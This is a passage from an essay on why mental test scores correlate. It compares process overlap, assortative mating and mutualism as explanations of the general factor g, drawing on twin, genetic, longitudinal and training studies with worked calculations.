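- Jean Piaget devised his tasks to study how children's thinking develops, and had no interest in ranking children. Lloyd Humphreys and colleagues gave 27 of them to 150 children in 1985 and found a strong general factor that went with IQ. The sample included extra children with mild intellectual disabilities, which probably inflated the correlations.

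All 861 correlations in Johnson and colleagues' twin data were positive too, and no test maker could have arranged that across three separate batteries.

The philosopher Gökhan Akbay offers a more careful version of Shalizi's suspicion in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, arguing that the field defined, measured and explained intelligence circularly, without benchmarks independent of the tests. That could help explain why IQ tests resemble one another, but it doesn't explain the results from Piaget's tasks.

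The positive manifold is therefore an empirical finding that could have turned out otherwise. Thomson showed that the average correlation among n tests cannot fall below −1 ÷ (n − 1), or −0.09 for twelve tests, so the correlations could not all have been strongly negative. But they could easily have been close to zero, as Guilford expected many of them to be.

Shalizi is right that g adds no evidence about causes beyond the correlations it summarises, and the reply is right that those correlations need explaining. The two disagree less about causes than their titles suggest. Shalizi allows that a single cause might exist. The reply allows that a suitably modified sampling theory might account for the facts, but says this would explain g without refuting it, much as height is a real difference between people even though it is the sum of many bones' lengths.

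Under sampling theory, if all the tests draw at random on the same pool, tests from different batteries also correlate at √(pq), and one factor fits them all. The reply is therefore wrong that the theory predicts different general factors for different batteries, which would contradict what Johnson and colleagues found.

Shalizi still calls the field a dead end "of almost no scientific value" in his notes *IQ, and Mental Testing More Generally*, last updated in 2025. His argument about causes doesn't support that verdict. The reply cites a large British study in which g at age 11 accounted for about 59% of the differences in mathematics exam results some five years later. A total of many separate abilities could be just as useful for prediction as a single ability.

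### Why correlations cannot settle it

In 2009 David Bartholomew, Ian Deary and Martin Lawn compared an updated version of Thomson's model with Spearman's and concluded that no statistical test could distinguish them. Bartholomew and Deary then worked with Mike Allerhand on a method for estimating a person's mental capacity under Thomson's model. Their 2013 paper, *Measuring mental capacity*, stresses that the two models fit the same data but imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

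Thomson's sampling model can match any loadings in Spearman's model if each test uses a share of the mental processes equal to the square of its loading. A test with a loading of 0.6, for example, would use 36% of them. Testing more people would therefore measure the correlations more precisely without favouring either model.

In *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a page of research notes, Shalizi suggests looking beyond correlations. He observes that if a few factors determine people's true scores on many tests, those scores must lie on a line, a plane or a similar low-dimensional surface. Thomson's model, with its many abilities, has no such limit. This difference is unlikely to distinguish it from Spearman's model, which gives every test a specific ability of its own. If those specific abilities are stable, true scores can vary in every direction under Spearman's model too.

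Evidence from brain damage counts against a literal reading of Thomson. Arthur Jensen, the best-known modern defender of g, pointed to people who have lost one ability through brain damage but kept others that usually correlate strongly with it. If two tests each use a random half of the mind's processes, they share about half of the processes each one needs, so damage that destroys one ability should usually harm the other too. Jensen also noted that repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards must use many of the same processes, yet these tasks correlate less strongly than vocabulary and block-pattern tests do.

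But these cases don't show that g is a single ability either. To explain them, Jensen compared the brain to two motors running off one battery. Both motors slow down as the battery runs low, but one can break without affecting the other. His battery resembles Hanson's resource parameter much more than it resembles an architectural feature.

### Executive processes as bottlenecks

In *Process Overlap Theory*, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway (2016) explain the positive manifold with two kinds of overlapping process. Executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, help with tests of every kind, while other processes help only with a particular kind of material, such as words or shapes. As Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) explain, the executive processes make all tests correlate, and the specialised ones make similar tests cluster.

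Suppose every test uses 100 processes, 60 drawn from a pool of 90 executive processes and 40 from a pool of 80 specific to the test's type of material. A verbal test and a spatial test would share about 40 processes and correlate at about 0.4. Two verbal tests would share about 20 more and correlate at about 0.6. These correlations produce a general factor with broad abilities beneath it, a structure found in real test batteries but not in Shalizi's simulation.

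Kovacs and Conway also dropped Thomson's assumption that processes simply add together. If a task needs several processes, strength in one cannot fully make up for weakness in another, so a weak executive process limits performance on every task that needs it. Someone who gets through the executive part of a verbal puzzle 50% of the time and the verbal part 90% of the time will solve 45% of such puzzles if success requires both. Perfect verbal skill would raise that to only 50%, while getting through the executive part 90% of the time would raise it to 81%.

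This would explain why mental tests correlate less strongly among high scorers, whose executive processes rarely limit their performance. On this theory, g is a summary of many processes, and Kovacs and Conway (2019) accordingly treat IQ as an index of specific abilities. Thomson had similarly compared factors to an index of the cost of living, which rises when rents or food prices rise but doesn't cause those increases.

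The best evidence for the theory comes from working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In a typical test, people remember a list of letters while checking whether sums are correct. In 2005 Michael Kane, David Hambrick and Conway reanalysed 14 data sets covering more than 3,100 young adults, and found a median correlation of 0.72 between working memory and reasoning ability. In an earlier study of 236 participants, Kane and colleagues found that working memory for words and for spatial patterns was largely the same ability, whereas simple recall depended much more on the material.

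These results fit a set of executive processes that many tasks share, but they fit a single executive ability equally well. A single ability used in every test would be the kind of common cause Spearman had in mind. Burgoyne and colleagues lean towards attention control, the ability to stay focused on what matters and disengage from what doesn't. They report that it had the highest loading on g of the broad abilities they examined. But when Naomi Friedman and colleagues measured three executive functions in 234 young adults in 2006, updating working memory was strongly related to intelligence, while suppressing habitual responses and switching between tasks were not. The executive functions are therefore not interchangeable, although one of them could still be mainly responsible for the general factor.

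Vocabulary results are hard for process overlap theory to explain. Choosing the right definition of a word takes little executive effort, yet vocabulary tests had some of the highest loadings in Johnson and colleagues' data. Kovacs and Conway could answer that executive processes helped people learn the words in the first place. That is plausible, but the explanation then depends on how abilities develop over years as well as on what a test demands while people take it.

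Attempts to train working memory have also been disappointing. A 2013 review by Monica Melby-Lervåg and Charles Hulme found short-term gains on the trained skills and no transfer to other abilities. If training had widened a bottleneck, people should have improved at many untrained tasks. But they may have only learned tricks for the exercises, in which case the training didn't widen the bottleneck and so didn't test the theory.

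Two commentaries published alongside the 2016 article show that the interpretation is unsettled. *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook* questions whether the processes psychologists infer from test scores correspond to processes in the brain. It suggests that g may be a composite biologically but still behave as a single trait psychologically. The other commentary's conclusion is in its title, *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016).

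### From g to one mechanism

Hanson did not include overlapping processes among his possible causes, but they weaken the inference from correlated abilities to a common cause. A single cause that affects every test makes positive correlations almost certain, whereas separate processes produce them only if the tests share enough of those processes. The positive correlations therefore favour a single cause somewhat, and Yudkowsky's "pretty weak evidence" is about right. The size of g adds almost no further evidence, because single-cause and overlapping-process models can both match it.

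The alternatives have very different implications for someone trying to build a better mind. If g were the total of 10,000 equal and independent processes, improving one of them by a standard deviation would add only 0.15 IQ points, and Yudkowsky's thirty points would take 200 such improvements. That is close to Hanson's picture of a mind made of many little pieces. If a few executive processes are bottlenecks, improving one could help with a wide range of tasks, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. But the gains would shrink as other processes became the bottleneck.

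## Could assortative mating produce the common factor?

Overlapping mental processes would make test scores correlate because of how each person's mind works. Hanson's first suggestion is that the correlation comes instead from assortative mating, in which people with different strengths have children together. An engineer could learn nothing about building minds from a correlation that arose this way, because it would result from how people choose partners.

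### How separate abilities become correlated

Suppose that verbal and spatial ability start out uncorrelated. One set of genetic variants affects verbal ability and another affects spatial ability. The two sets are unlinked, meaning they sit on different chromosomes, so inheriting a variant from one set doesn't change the chance of inheriting a variant from the other.

The children of a verbally gifted mother and a spatially gifted father will tend to inherit variants that help verbal ability from her and variants that help spatial ability from him. If such couples are common, children who have many variants that help one ability will tend to have many that help the other. When those children grow up and produce eggs or sperm, the reshuffling of their genes breaks up half of this association. The other half remains, and the new generation of couples adds to it.

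The size of the effect depends on heritability, the share of the variance in a trait that comes from genetic differences between people in a particular population. Let both abilities have a heritability of 0.5, and let each partner's verbal ability correlate at 0.3 with the other's spatial ability. People choose partners for their abilities and not directly for their genes, so the genetic match is weaker than the visible one:

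covariance of one partner's verbal genes with the other's spatial genes = 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.075

(Covariance measures how far two things vary together. For abilities scaled to a standard deviation of 1, it equals the correlation.) A child gets half of each parent's genes, so each match between the parents counts for ½ × ½, or a quarter, in the child. There are two such matches, because the mother's verbal genes go with the father's spatial genes and the father's verbal genes go with the mother's spatial genes:

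correlation between the abilities in the children = ¼ × 0.075 + ¼ × 0.075 = 0.0375

After one generation, then, the two abilities correlate at about 0.04. Each later generation keeps half of the existing correlation and adds another 0.0375, which gives 0.056, 0.066 and 0.070, and eventually 0.075. In general:

long-run correlation = partner correlation × first heritability × second heritability

The population geneticists Veller and Coop (2024), in *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding*, reach an equivalent result using a different approach. They calculate how much cross-trait mating would make variants for one trait appear to affect a second trait in a genetic study. In the long run, the ratio of the false effect to a real one is about heritability × partner correlation, or 0.15 here, which is also the correlation between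 the two sets of genetic influences. Genes account for only half of the variance in each ability, so the abilities correlate at half that, 0.075. If the matching runs in only one direction (verbal women with spatial men, say, but not the reverse), Veller and Coop find half the effect.

The calculation assumes many variants with small effects that add up, environments unrelated to those genes, and a partner correlation that stays constant across generations. It also leaves out matching on the same ability. If partners also correlated at 0.3 on the same ability, the long-run correlation would rise to about 0.1. Real populations may not have reached their long-run values, since *Genetic similarity between relatives provides evidence on the presence and history* reports that relatives are still becoming more genetically alike each generation for psychosocial traits.

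Two mental tests with typical loadings of 0.6 on the common factor correlate at 0.36, about five times the long-run figure in the example. For assortative mating to produce a correlation of 0.36, the partner correlation would have to be 1.44 if the tests' heritabilities were 0.5, which is impossible because correlations cannot exceed 1. If the heritabilities were 0.8, the partner correlation would have to be 0.56.

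### A dozen abilities at once

The example also makes Hanson's case easier because it has only two abilities. The positive manifold covers every pair of tests in a battery, and couples cannot match strongly on every pair if the abilities start out independent.

If twelve abilities are independent and each has a variance of 1, a person's total score has a variance of 12. If every ability in one partner correlated at 0.3 with every ability in the other, the partners' totals would have a covariance of 12 × 12 × 0.3, or 43.2. Dividing by 12 gives a correlation of 3.6 between the totals, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. The average correlation between one partner's abilities and the other's can therefore be no higher than one twelfth, about 0.08, and it would be that high only if every couple had identical totals.

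Suppose instead that couples' totals correlate at 0.4, roughly the figure for real couples' intelligence. The average correlation between one ability in one partner and a different ability in the other is then only 0.03. If the heritabilities are 0.5, the abilities eventually correlate with each other at about 0.01, and even heritabilities of 0.8 raise this only to about 0.03. Assortative mating can produce moderate correlations among two or three abilities, but only very weak ones among twelve.

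### How closely do couples match?

Couples resemble each other in intelligence. Estimates of the correlation between partners' scores mostly fall between 0.2 and 0.5. When Tanya Horwitz and colleagues pooled earlier research in 2023, they found correlations of about 0.4 for cognitive ability and 0.5 for education, compared with about 0.15 for psychiatric conditions.

Some of this resemblance could develop after people meet, since couples share books, friends and habits. Torvik, Sunde and colleagues (2024), in *Non-random mating patterns within and across education and mental and somatic health*, largely avoided this problem by using school grades from age 16. They studied all 93,963 couples in Norway who had their first child between 2016 and 2020. Partners' grades correlated at 0.43 and their eventual levels of education at 0.47. One partner's grades correlated with the other's education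 at 0.43 or 0.44, depending on the sex, so the match across the two traits was about as strong as the match within each.

This supports Hanson less than it seems to, because grades and education already correlate at 0.66 within the same person. If people choose partners only for their education, the partners' grades will match too. A cross-trait correlation between partners can therefore result from the correlation within each person as well as cause it. Verbal and spatial ability also already correlate within people today, so a match between one partner's vocabulary and the other's spatial skill doesn't show that assortative mating first linked the two abilities.

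Torvik and colleagues also tested what people were matching on. If couples chose each other purely for education, the correlation between a person and their partner's sibling should equal the partner correlation multiplied by the sibling correlation. The observed correlation was higher for both grades and education. Among people whose partners had not been to university, 44.5% had a degree-level education if the partner's sibling did, compared with 28.1% if the sibling did not. People seem to match on something that a partner's own qualifications only partly measure, such as family background or a broader set of qualities. Matching on family background could weaken the genetic effect in the worked example, which assumes that people choose partners for the abilities themselves.

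### Height and IQ

Height and IQ are a good test of whether cross-trait mating can connect traits in practice, because they share little obvious biology, yet taller people score slightly higher on IQ tests (the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.2). *The Genetic Correlation between Height and IQ* (Keller, Garver-Apgar and colleagues, 2013) used data on 7,905 people from 2,936 families in Colorado and Australia, including identical and fraternal twins, their siblings and their parents.

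Partners' IQs correlated at 0.35 and their heights at 0.20. Women's IQ correlated with their partners' height at 0.18, and men's IQ with their partners' height at 0.11. Keller and colleagues used the parents' data to calculate how much genetic overlap between height and IQ this matching should produce, and compared it with the overlap they found. They attributed the rest of the overlap to pleiotropy, in which a single variant affects both traits.

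In the study, assortative mating and pleiotropy contributed about equally to the genetic covariance between height and IQ, and a model that left out either one fit the data significantly worse. With each trait's total variance set to 1, mating raised this covariance from an estimated 0.03 under random mating to 0.08 in men, and from 0.08 to 0.15 in women, increases of about 0.05 and 0.07. The simple formula gives almost the same answer. Multiplying the average cross-trait partner correlation of 0.145 by the average heritabilities of IQ (0.62) and height (0.74) gives 0.07.

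So Hanson's mechanism is real, and it accounts for a large part of the correlation in this case, though the correlation is small. The estimates rely on the usual twin-study assumption that identical twins don't experience more similar environments than fraternal twins in ways that matter for the trait.

### Evidence from DNA

Geneticists can look for the same effect in people's DNA. Under random mating, the variants on a person's odd-numbered chromosomes should not predict those on the even-numbered ones. If people with many height-increasing variants on the odd chromosomes also tend to have many on the even ones, their ancestors probably paired up by height. *The genetic basis of major depressive disorder* describes this test and its use in studying how depression is linked to other traits. Differences in ancestry can produce the same pattern, so researchers have to rule them out first.

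Cross-trait mating also affects the genetic correlation, a standard estimate of how far the variants associated with one trait are also associated with another. Researchers have often read a high genetic correlation as evidence of pleiotropy. Border, Athanasiadis and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-trait assortative mating is widespread and inflates genetic correlation estimates*, compared genetic correlations with the correlations between partners for many pairs of traits. The partner correlations accounted for 74% of the variation in the genetic correlations.

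That figure may overstate the importance of mating. Suppose that variants affecting body weight also affect blood pressure, and that people choose partners for their weight alone. One partner's weight will still correlate with the other's blood pressure, and the two traits will have a high genetic correlation, even though cross-trait preferences caused neither correlation.

*Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* (Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2025) separated these explanations by comparing children's genes with their parents'. A child receives one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, so the comparison removes nearly all of the associations that mating creates between chromosomes. The study combined data on 34 traits from 17 groups of participants. For 22 pairs of traits, the genetic correlation differed significantly from the standard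 estimate. The correlation between education and body mass index, for example, shrank from −0.29 to −0.07.

Tan and colleagues then repeated the comparison with partner correlations, which accounted for 41% of the variation in the standard genetic correlations but only 15% in the family-based ones. This supports Border and colleagues' claim that assortative mating inflates the standard correlations, although parents' influence on the home environment may also contribute. For many pairs of traits the two estimates were similar, which suggests that much of the genetic overlap between human traits is real.

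The data included only one measure of cognitive performance, so they cannot show how assortative mating affects the correlations between different mental abilities. Common genetic variants accounted for 18.8% of the variance in cognitive performance in the family-based analysis and 18.6% in the standard one, with no sign of the inflation that assortative mating should cause. An earlier sibling study by Laurence Howe and colleagues found 14% in the family-based analysis and 24% in the standard one. The newer estimates are more precise, but volunteers for genetic research tend to be better educated than average, which can hide the effects of assortative mating.

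### Comparing siblings and twins

Comparing siblings is the best way to find out whether assortative mating produced the positive manifold. Assortative mating gives some families many of both the verbal and the spatial variants and other families few of either. Within a family, however, each child inherits a random half of each parent's genes, and verbal and spatial variants on different chromosomes are inherited independently. So a girl who gets more of those verbal variants than her brother is no more likely than he is to get more of the spatial ones.

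If assortative mating alone caused the positive manifold, the sibling with the better vocabulary should do no better, on average, at copying patterns with blocks. Veller and Coop show that variants on the same chromosome bias sibling comparisons slightly downwards while the effects of mating are still building up, but that this bias disappears in the long run. The correlation between sibling differences on the two tests should therefore be about zero or slightly negative.

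Jensen made this comparison in 1980 with schoolchildren's scores on several tests. He reported nearly the same general factor in the differences between siblings as in the differences between families, which contradicts the prediction. The result doesn't establish that the abilities share genes, because an illness could also lower all of one child's scores, or a good teacher could raise them.

Twins help to separate genes from experiences like these. Researchers can correlate one twin's vocabulary score with the other twin's score on block patterns. If only mating connects the two abilities, this correlation should be the same for identical and fraternal twins. Both kinds of twins share the family average, and the random draws that make fraternal twins differ are independent for the two abilities. If the same genetic variants affect both abilities, the correlation should be higher for identical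 twins.

As a result, researchers using a standard twin study would mistake the effect of cross-trait mating for an effect of the twins' shared home environment. Keller and colleagues warn about this error in earlier work on height and IQ. If mating had produced g, standard twin studies should find that shared homes account for it. In a 2014 study of middle-aged male twins, Matthew Panizzon and colleagues instead estimated that genes accounted for 86% of the variance in the general factor. Their estimate may be somewhat high or low, but mating between people with separate abilities should have produced one close to zero.

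Other sibling studies use a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the estimated effects of many genetic variants. Scores for cognitive ability predict which of two siblings will do better on tests, though less well than they predict differences between unrelated people. Among several thousand pairs of British fraternal twins, about half of the effect remained when twins were compared with each other. In a more recent analysis of 4,642 British sibling pairs, 88% remained. All the researchers on the later study work for and own shares in a company with a commercial interest in the score, and they did not publish its full formula. However, they got similar results with a score built from public data.

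These results matter less for Hanson's argument than they appear to. Even if IQ were merely the sum of twelve unrelated abilities, a score that included the variants for all of them would predict which sibling had the higher IQ. A more useful study would build a score for vocabulary alone and test whether it predicts sibling differences in spatial ability.

Comparing siblings can still mislead if the vocabulary score comes from a study of unrelated people. Veller and Coop point out that if cross-trait mating has connected the two abilities, researchers studying unrelated people will mistake some spatial variants for vocabulary variants and include them in the score. The score would then predict spatial differences between siblings even if no variant affected both abilities. Estimating the variants' effects within families would largely avoid this problem, but it requires very large samples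 of relatives who have all taken several different tests. The same problem limits what researchers can conclude from a genetic general factor, a common dimension in the genetic influences on different tests, when they estimate it from unrelated people.

### Mice that do not choose their mates

Laboratory mice provide a rougher check, because breeders decide which mice to pair and don't usually consider how well the mice learn. In 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues tested 56 genetically varied mice on five kinds of learning, including finding their way through water, telling smells apart and associating a signal with a shock. The tasks made different demands on the animals' senses, movements and motivation. Performance on all five tasks was positively correlated, and one factor accounted for 38% of the variance.

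Michael Galsworthy and colleagues had found a similar factor a year earlier in 40 mice, accounting for 31% of the variance, and Matzel's group found one again in a later sample of 241. But in 2003, Charles Locurto and colleagues found little sign of a general factor using their own set of tasks. The result seems to depend on which tasks researchers choose and how they score them.

A general factor in mice may also differ from g in people. A timid mouse could do badly on many tasks because it explores less, and Matzel and colleagues found that mice that explored more also learned better. Still, these mice show that positive correlations across varied learning tasks can arise without any preference for clever mates.

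### What mating adds to g

Assortative mating could hardly have created g, but it can strengthen a general factor that already exists for some other reason. Once abilities correlate, people who choose partners for their overall intelligence bring together genetic variants for all of these abilities in their children.

In Keller and colleagues' model, assortative mating had raised the additive genetic variance of IQ (the part in which variants' effects add up) by 28%, so about 22% of the present additive variance comes from it. They attribute about 62% of the variance in IQ to additive genetic effects, so as a rough estimate, assortative mating contributes about 14% of the total.

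In a battery of twelve tests that each load at 0.6 on g, the total score has a variance of 59.5, and the 14% due to assortative mating is about 8. Spread evenly over the 144 variances and covariances that make up the total, this comes to 0.056 each. Removing that amount from each would lower the average correlation between tests from 0.36 to about 0.32. Assortative mating would then account for roughly a tenth of g, and rather less if couples match mainly on family background. Most of the positive manifold must come from something that affects several abilities in the same person, such as Hanson's other two suggestions, complementarities and a shared resource.

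## Do mental abilities become correlated because they help one another?

Hanson called his second suggestion "task ability complementarities" but never defined the phrase. The closest developed theory is mutualism, the view that abilities start out independent and become correlated because each helps the others grow. For example, children who can pick out the separate sounds in words learn to read more easily, and *Cognitive and Academic Skills in Two Developmental Cohorts of Different Ability Level* notes that learning to read also makes them better at picking out sounds. If many pairs of abilities help each other like this, a child with a few strengths will end up somewhat ahead in everything.

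### The growth equation

In 2006 van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, put this idea into mathematical form. They adapted an equation that biologists use for species that benefit one another:

growth rate of xᵢ = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢxᵢ × (sum of Mᵢⱼxⱼ) ÷ Kᵢ

- xᵢ is the current level of ability i, such as vocabulary.
- aᵢ sets how fast the ability grows.
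- Kᵢ is the ability's own limit, the level it would reach without any help. Van der Maas and colleagues have in mind mainly biological constraints, such as the size and speed of the brain systems involved.
- Mᵢⱼ is how much each unit of ability j helps ability i. The sum covers all the other abilities.

The first term of the equation describes how an ability would develop alone, growing slowly at first, then speeding up, and levelling off at its limit. The second term adds the help from other abilities. People differ in their limits, growth speeds and starting levels, but the links between abilities (M) are the same for everyone.

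An ability stops growing when its growth rate reaches zero. Setting the equation to zero, dividing by aᵢxᵢ and multiplying by Kᵢ gives the resting state:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + sum of Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Each adult ability therefore equals its own limit plus contributions from the others. It does not depend on the starting level or the growth speed, so a slow starter ends up at the same level as a fast one with the same limits.

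Suppose there are only two abilities, verbal (V) and spatial (S), and each adds 0.3 of its level to the other:

V = K(V) + 0.3 × S

S = K(S) + 0.3 × V

Substituting each equation into the other gives:

V = (K(V) + 0.3 × K(S)) ÷ 0.91

S = (K(S) + 0.3 × K(V)) ÷ 0.91

A child whose verbal and spatial limits are both 10 will reach about 14.3 in each ability. If her verbal limit were 12 instead, her verbal ability would reach 16.5 and her spatial ability would also rise, to 14.9.

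Suppose the two limits are independent across people and each has a variance of 1. The division by 0.91 doesn't affect the correlation, so we can leave it out. V and S then have a covariance of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and each ability has a variance of 1 + 0.3² = 1.09. Their correlation is 0.6 ÷ 1.09, or about 0.55, even though nothing in the model affects both limits.

When more abilities help one another, much weaker links are enough to make them correlate. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities, independent limits and links of 0.05. The abilities correlated at close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. By the same mathematics, twelve abilities need links of only about 0.056 to correlate at 0.36, the typical correlation between two mental tests.

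The links can differ in strength, and some can even be negative. When van der Maas and colleagues made about a fifth of them negative, as if time spent on one ability left a child less time for another, the correlations were still mostly positive. When they put the abilities into four groups, with strong links within each group and weak ones between groups, they got four broad factors with a general factor above them, much like the structure of real test batteries.

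In this model, g reflects roughly the total of a person's limits. Two people can have the same g for different reasons, one because she has an excellent memory and the other because she has no serious weakness. The same is true if tests correlate because they draw on overlapping processes, but mutualism fits the evidence from brain damage better. Abilities that helped each other grow in childhood need not depend on each other in adulthood, so an injury can destroy one without harming the other.

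### Do abilities predict each other's growth?

Some versions of mutualism imply exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model, so researchers have to follow people over time to distinguish them. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 on vocabulary and abstract pattern puzzles, and retested 566 of them about eighteen months later. They asked whether, among people with the same initial puzzle score, those with better vocabularies improved more at the puzzles, and vice versa. They call this effect coupling.

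Kievit and colleagues compared three models. In the first, one general ability grows and raises both scores. In the second, Cattell's investment theory, reasoning helps people acquire knowledge, but knowledge doesn't help reasoning. In the third, each helps the other, as mutualism predicts. The third model fitted the data best by a wide margin.

The effects were small, with vocabulary accounting for about 4% of the variation in reasoning gains and reasoning for about 2% of the variation in vocabulary gains. Kievit and colleagues expected stronger coupling in younger children, who develop faster. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019) found this stronger coupling in 227 children tested at about ages 6, 7 and 8.

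*Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* (Griffiths, Kievit and Norbury, 2022) extended the work to 501 English schoolchildren, 129 of whom had a language disorder. The children took a picture vocabulary test and a test of copying patterns with blocks. Coupling was about as strong in the children with language disorder as in the others. Fewer than 200 children took the final tests, partly because the pandemic closed schools, and the estimates for that stage are imprecise.

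| Study | Ages | Vocabulary → reasoning gains | Reasoning → vocabulary gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kievit and colleagues, 2017 | 14–25 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Kievit and colleagues, 2019 | 6–8 | 0.33, then 0.45 | 0.22, then 0.28 |
| Griffiths and colleagues | 7–13 | 0.22, then 0.33 | 0.17, then 0.29 |

The figures give the extra gain, in standard deviations of the gains, for each standard deviation of the other ability.

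Other studies have found coupling in one direction only, or not at all. Fiedler, Barton and Kipman (2025), in *Cross-Lagged Relationships Between Cognitive Ability and Math Achievement*, followed German pupils through the first four years of school. Cognitive ability predicted later mathematics scores, but the effects of mathematics on later ability were all below 0.20, the study's chosen cut-off for practical importance. Including those effects still improved the model's fit, so they may be real but small. Only 366 of the 1,726 children who started the study had complete data.

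Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (*Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, 2024) tested 341 German students twice, a year apart, and found that reasoning did not predict gains in acquired knowledge. But students who enjoyed thinking improved more at reasoning, and better reasoners came to enjoy thinking more. This result fits the economic sense of complementarity that Hanson may have had in mind. Deserno, Fuhrmann and colleagues (*Longitudinal development of language and fine motor skills is correlated*, 2022) found that infants' language and hand control improved together, but neither led to gains in the other.

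Mutualism needs most links to be positive, not all, so it could still be true despite several such failures. But the more exceptions it allows, the more researchers need to know which links exist. *Beyond Structure and Change* reports that interactions between mental processes vary with a child's age and from one child to another, whereas the links M in the original equation are constant and the same for everyone.

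### Coupling without any help

Coupling can also appear when neither ability affects the other. Suppose people whose abilities never change take vocabulary and reasoning tests twice. The two tests correlate at 0.5, and each correlates with its own retest at only 0.8, because luck and tiredness affect the scores. Ann and Beth get the same reasoning score the first time, but Ann has the better vocabulary score. Since the two abilities are correlated, Ann is probably the better reasoner, and luck or tiredness hid the difference. She will tend to score higher than Beth on the reasoning retest, and it will look as if her vocabulary helped her reasoning improve.

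The size of this false effect follows from the correlations:

(0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5²) = 0.13 standard deviations of the reasoning score

Gains vary less than scores, with a standard deviation of 0.63 in this example. The false effect is therefore 0.13 ÷ 0.63, or 0.21, in the units of the table above. This is almost the same as the 0.20 that Kievit and colleagues found for vocabulary in 2017.

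The 2019 study got nearly the same results with and without a correction for measurement error. But the correction used each test's internal consistency, which measures how well the questions agree within one sitting and captures little of the error caused by someone having a bad day. Kievit and colleagues also simulated 1,000 data sets in which a single general ability drove all growth, and their method correctly preferred the general-ability model in 999 of them. This suggests the method can recognize that model when it is true, but the simulation did not include people like Ann and Beth, who have two stable, correlated abilities.

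Kimmo Sorjonen and colleagues have pressed this criticism since 2023, when they argued that the 2017 result could be spurious. *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* (Sorjonen, Melin and Melin, 2026) challenges a newer study by Ren and three colleagues, who tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and concluded that learning associations and reasoning strengthen each other. Sorjonen and colleagues could not get the data, so they simulated data with the same correlations and fitted five models. One suggested that learning ability increases later reasoning. Two with the time order reversed suggested that each ability reduces growth in the other, one showed no effect, and the last fitted well without including any influence between the abilities.

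Some of this disagreement counts less against mutualism than it seems to. The model that showed no effect did not adjust for how good each child already was at the skill. Mutualism requires that adjustment because, in its equation, growth slows as an ability nears its resting level. But all five models fitted well, so the data cannot show which is right.

Even a perfect measurement of growth would not rule out other explanations. A good teacher could raise vocabulary this year and reasoning next year without either ability helping the other. Kievit and colleagues think a general factor and mutual help most likely work together, and Hofman (2024) also allows for a combination. The direct test is to improve one ability and see whether the others improve too.

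### Training one skill at a time

Psychologists have often tested whether training one ability improves others, and the results are the hardest evidence for mutualism to explain. In 2016 Melby-Lervåg and Hulme, with Thomas Redick, reviewed working-memory training again, combining 145 experimental comparisons. As before, people improved at similar memory tasks, but they showed no convincing gain in reasoning, verbal ability, reading comprehension or arithmetic over control groups that also did some kind of training. In 2019 Giovanni Sala and colleagues pooled earlier meta-analyses, adding video games, music and chess, and found no effect on distant skills after correcting for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results.

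A more favourable 2015 meta-analysis by Jacky Au and colleagues covered twenty studies of one memory exercise and found an average gain in reasoning of 0.24 standard deviations, or between three and four IQ points. Much of that gain came from comparisons with people who had done nothing and may have been less motivated at the second test.

Mutualists can reply that their theory predicts only small transfer. With twelve abilities and links of 0.056, raising one ability by one standard deviation and keeping it there would eventually raise each of the others by 0.13 standard deviations. A more realistic gain of half a standard deviation would raise them by about 0.065, which an experiment would need nearly 4,000 people in each group to detect reliably.

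This reply works for single experiments but less well for meta-analyses, which combine enough people to detect quite small effects. Mutualists therefore also need to argue that a few weeks of training is too short. Their equation describes years of growth, and most experimenters test people soon after the training ends. The equation also implies that training has no lasting effect unless it raises an ability's limit, since the levels at which abilities settle don't depend on how far ahead a child was earlier.

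It is also difficult to choose which skill to train. Van der Maas and colleagues show that an ability can have a high loading on g either because it helps many others or because many others help it. The benefits of training it would spread to other abilities in the first case but hardly at all in the second, and the loading doesn't distinguish the two cases.

These replies are reasonable, but they make mutualism harder to test. If strong transfer would support the theory but weak transfer wouldn't count against it, researchers can learn little from training studies until someone measures the links independently. The results still rule out a mind with a few strong links. In the two-ability example, a lasting gain in verbal ability would raise spatial ability by 0.3 times as much, and experimenters should have noticed effects of that size.

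### What schooling does to IQ

School is a much longer intervention than any laboratory training, and it works on many skills at once. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by about one to five points. They included three kinds of study:

- Some compared people who had the same test scores early in life but then stayed at school for different lengths of time. These gave about 1.2 points a year.
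- Others used changes in the law that made pupils stay at school longer, and gave about 2.1 points.
- The third group compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but have had different amounts of schooling. These gave about 5.2 points.

The changes in the law are especially useful evidence, because the extra schooling they required cannot be explained by bright children choosing to stay on. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found gains in every broad category of ability they examined, and the gains persisted into later life.

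Mutualism could explain why school might succeed where training fails. In the twelve-ability example, raising every limit by one point raises every ability by about 2.6 points, because each gain raises the others. Raising a single limit by one point raises that ability by only 1.1 points and the others by 0.14 each. However, schools could also raise IQ by teaching many separate skills that don't help one another. The gains support mutualism only if they are larger than direct teaching can explain, and these studies did not measure that.

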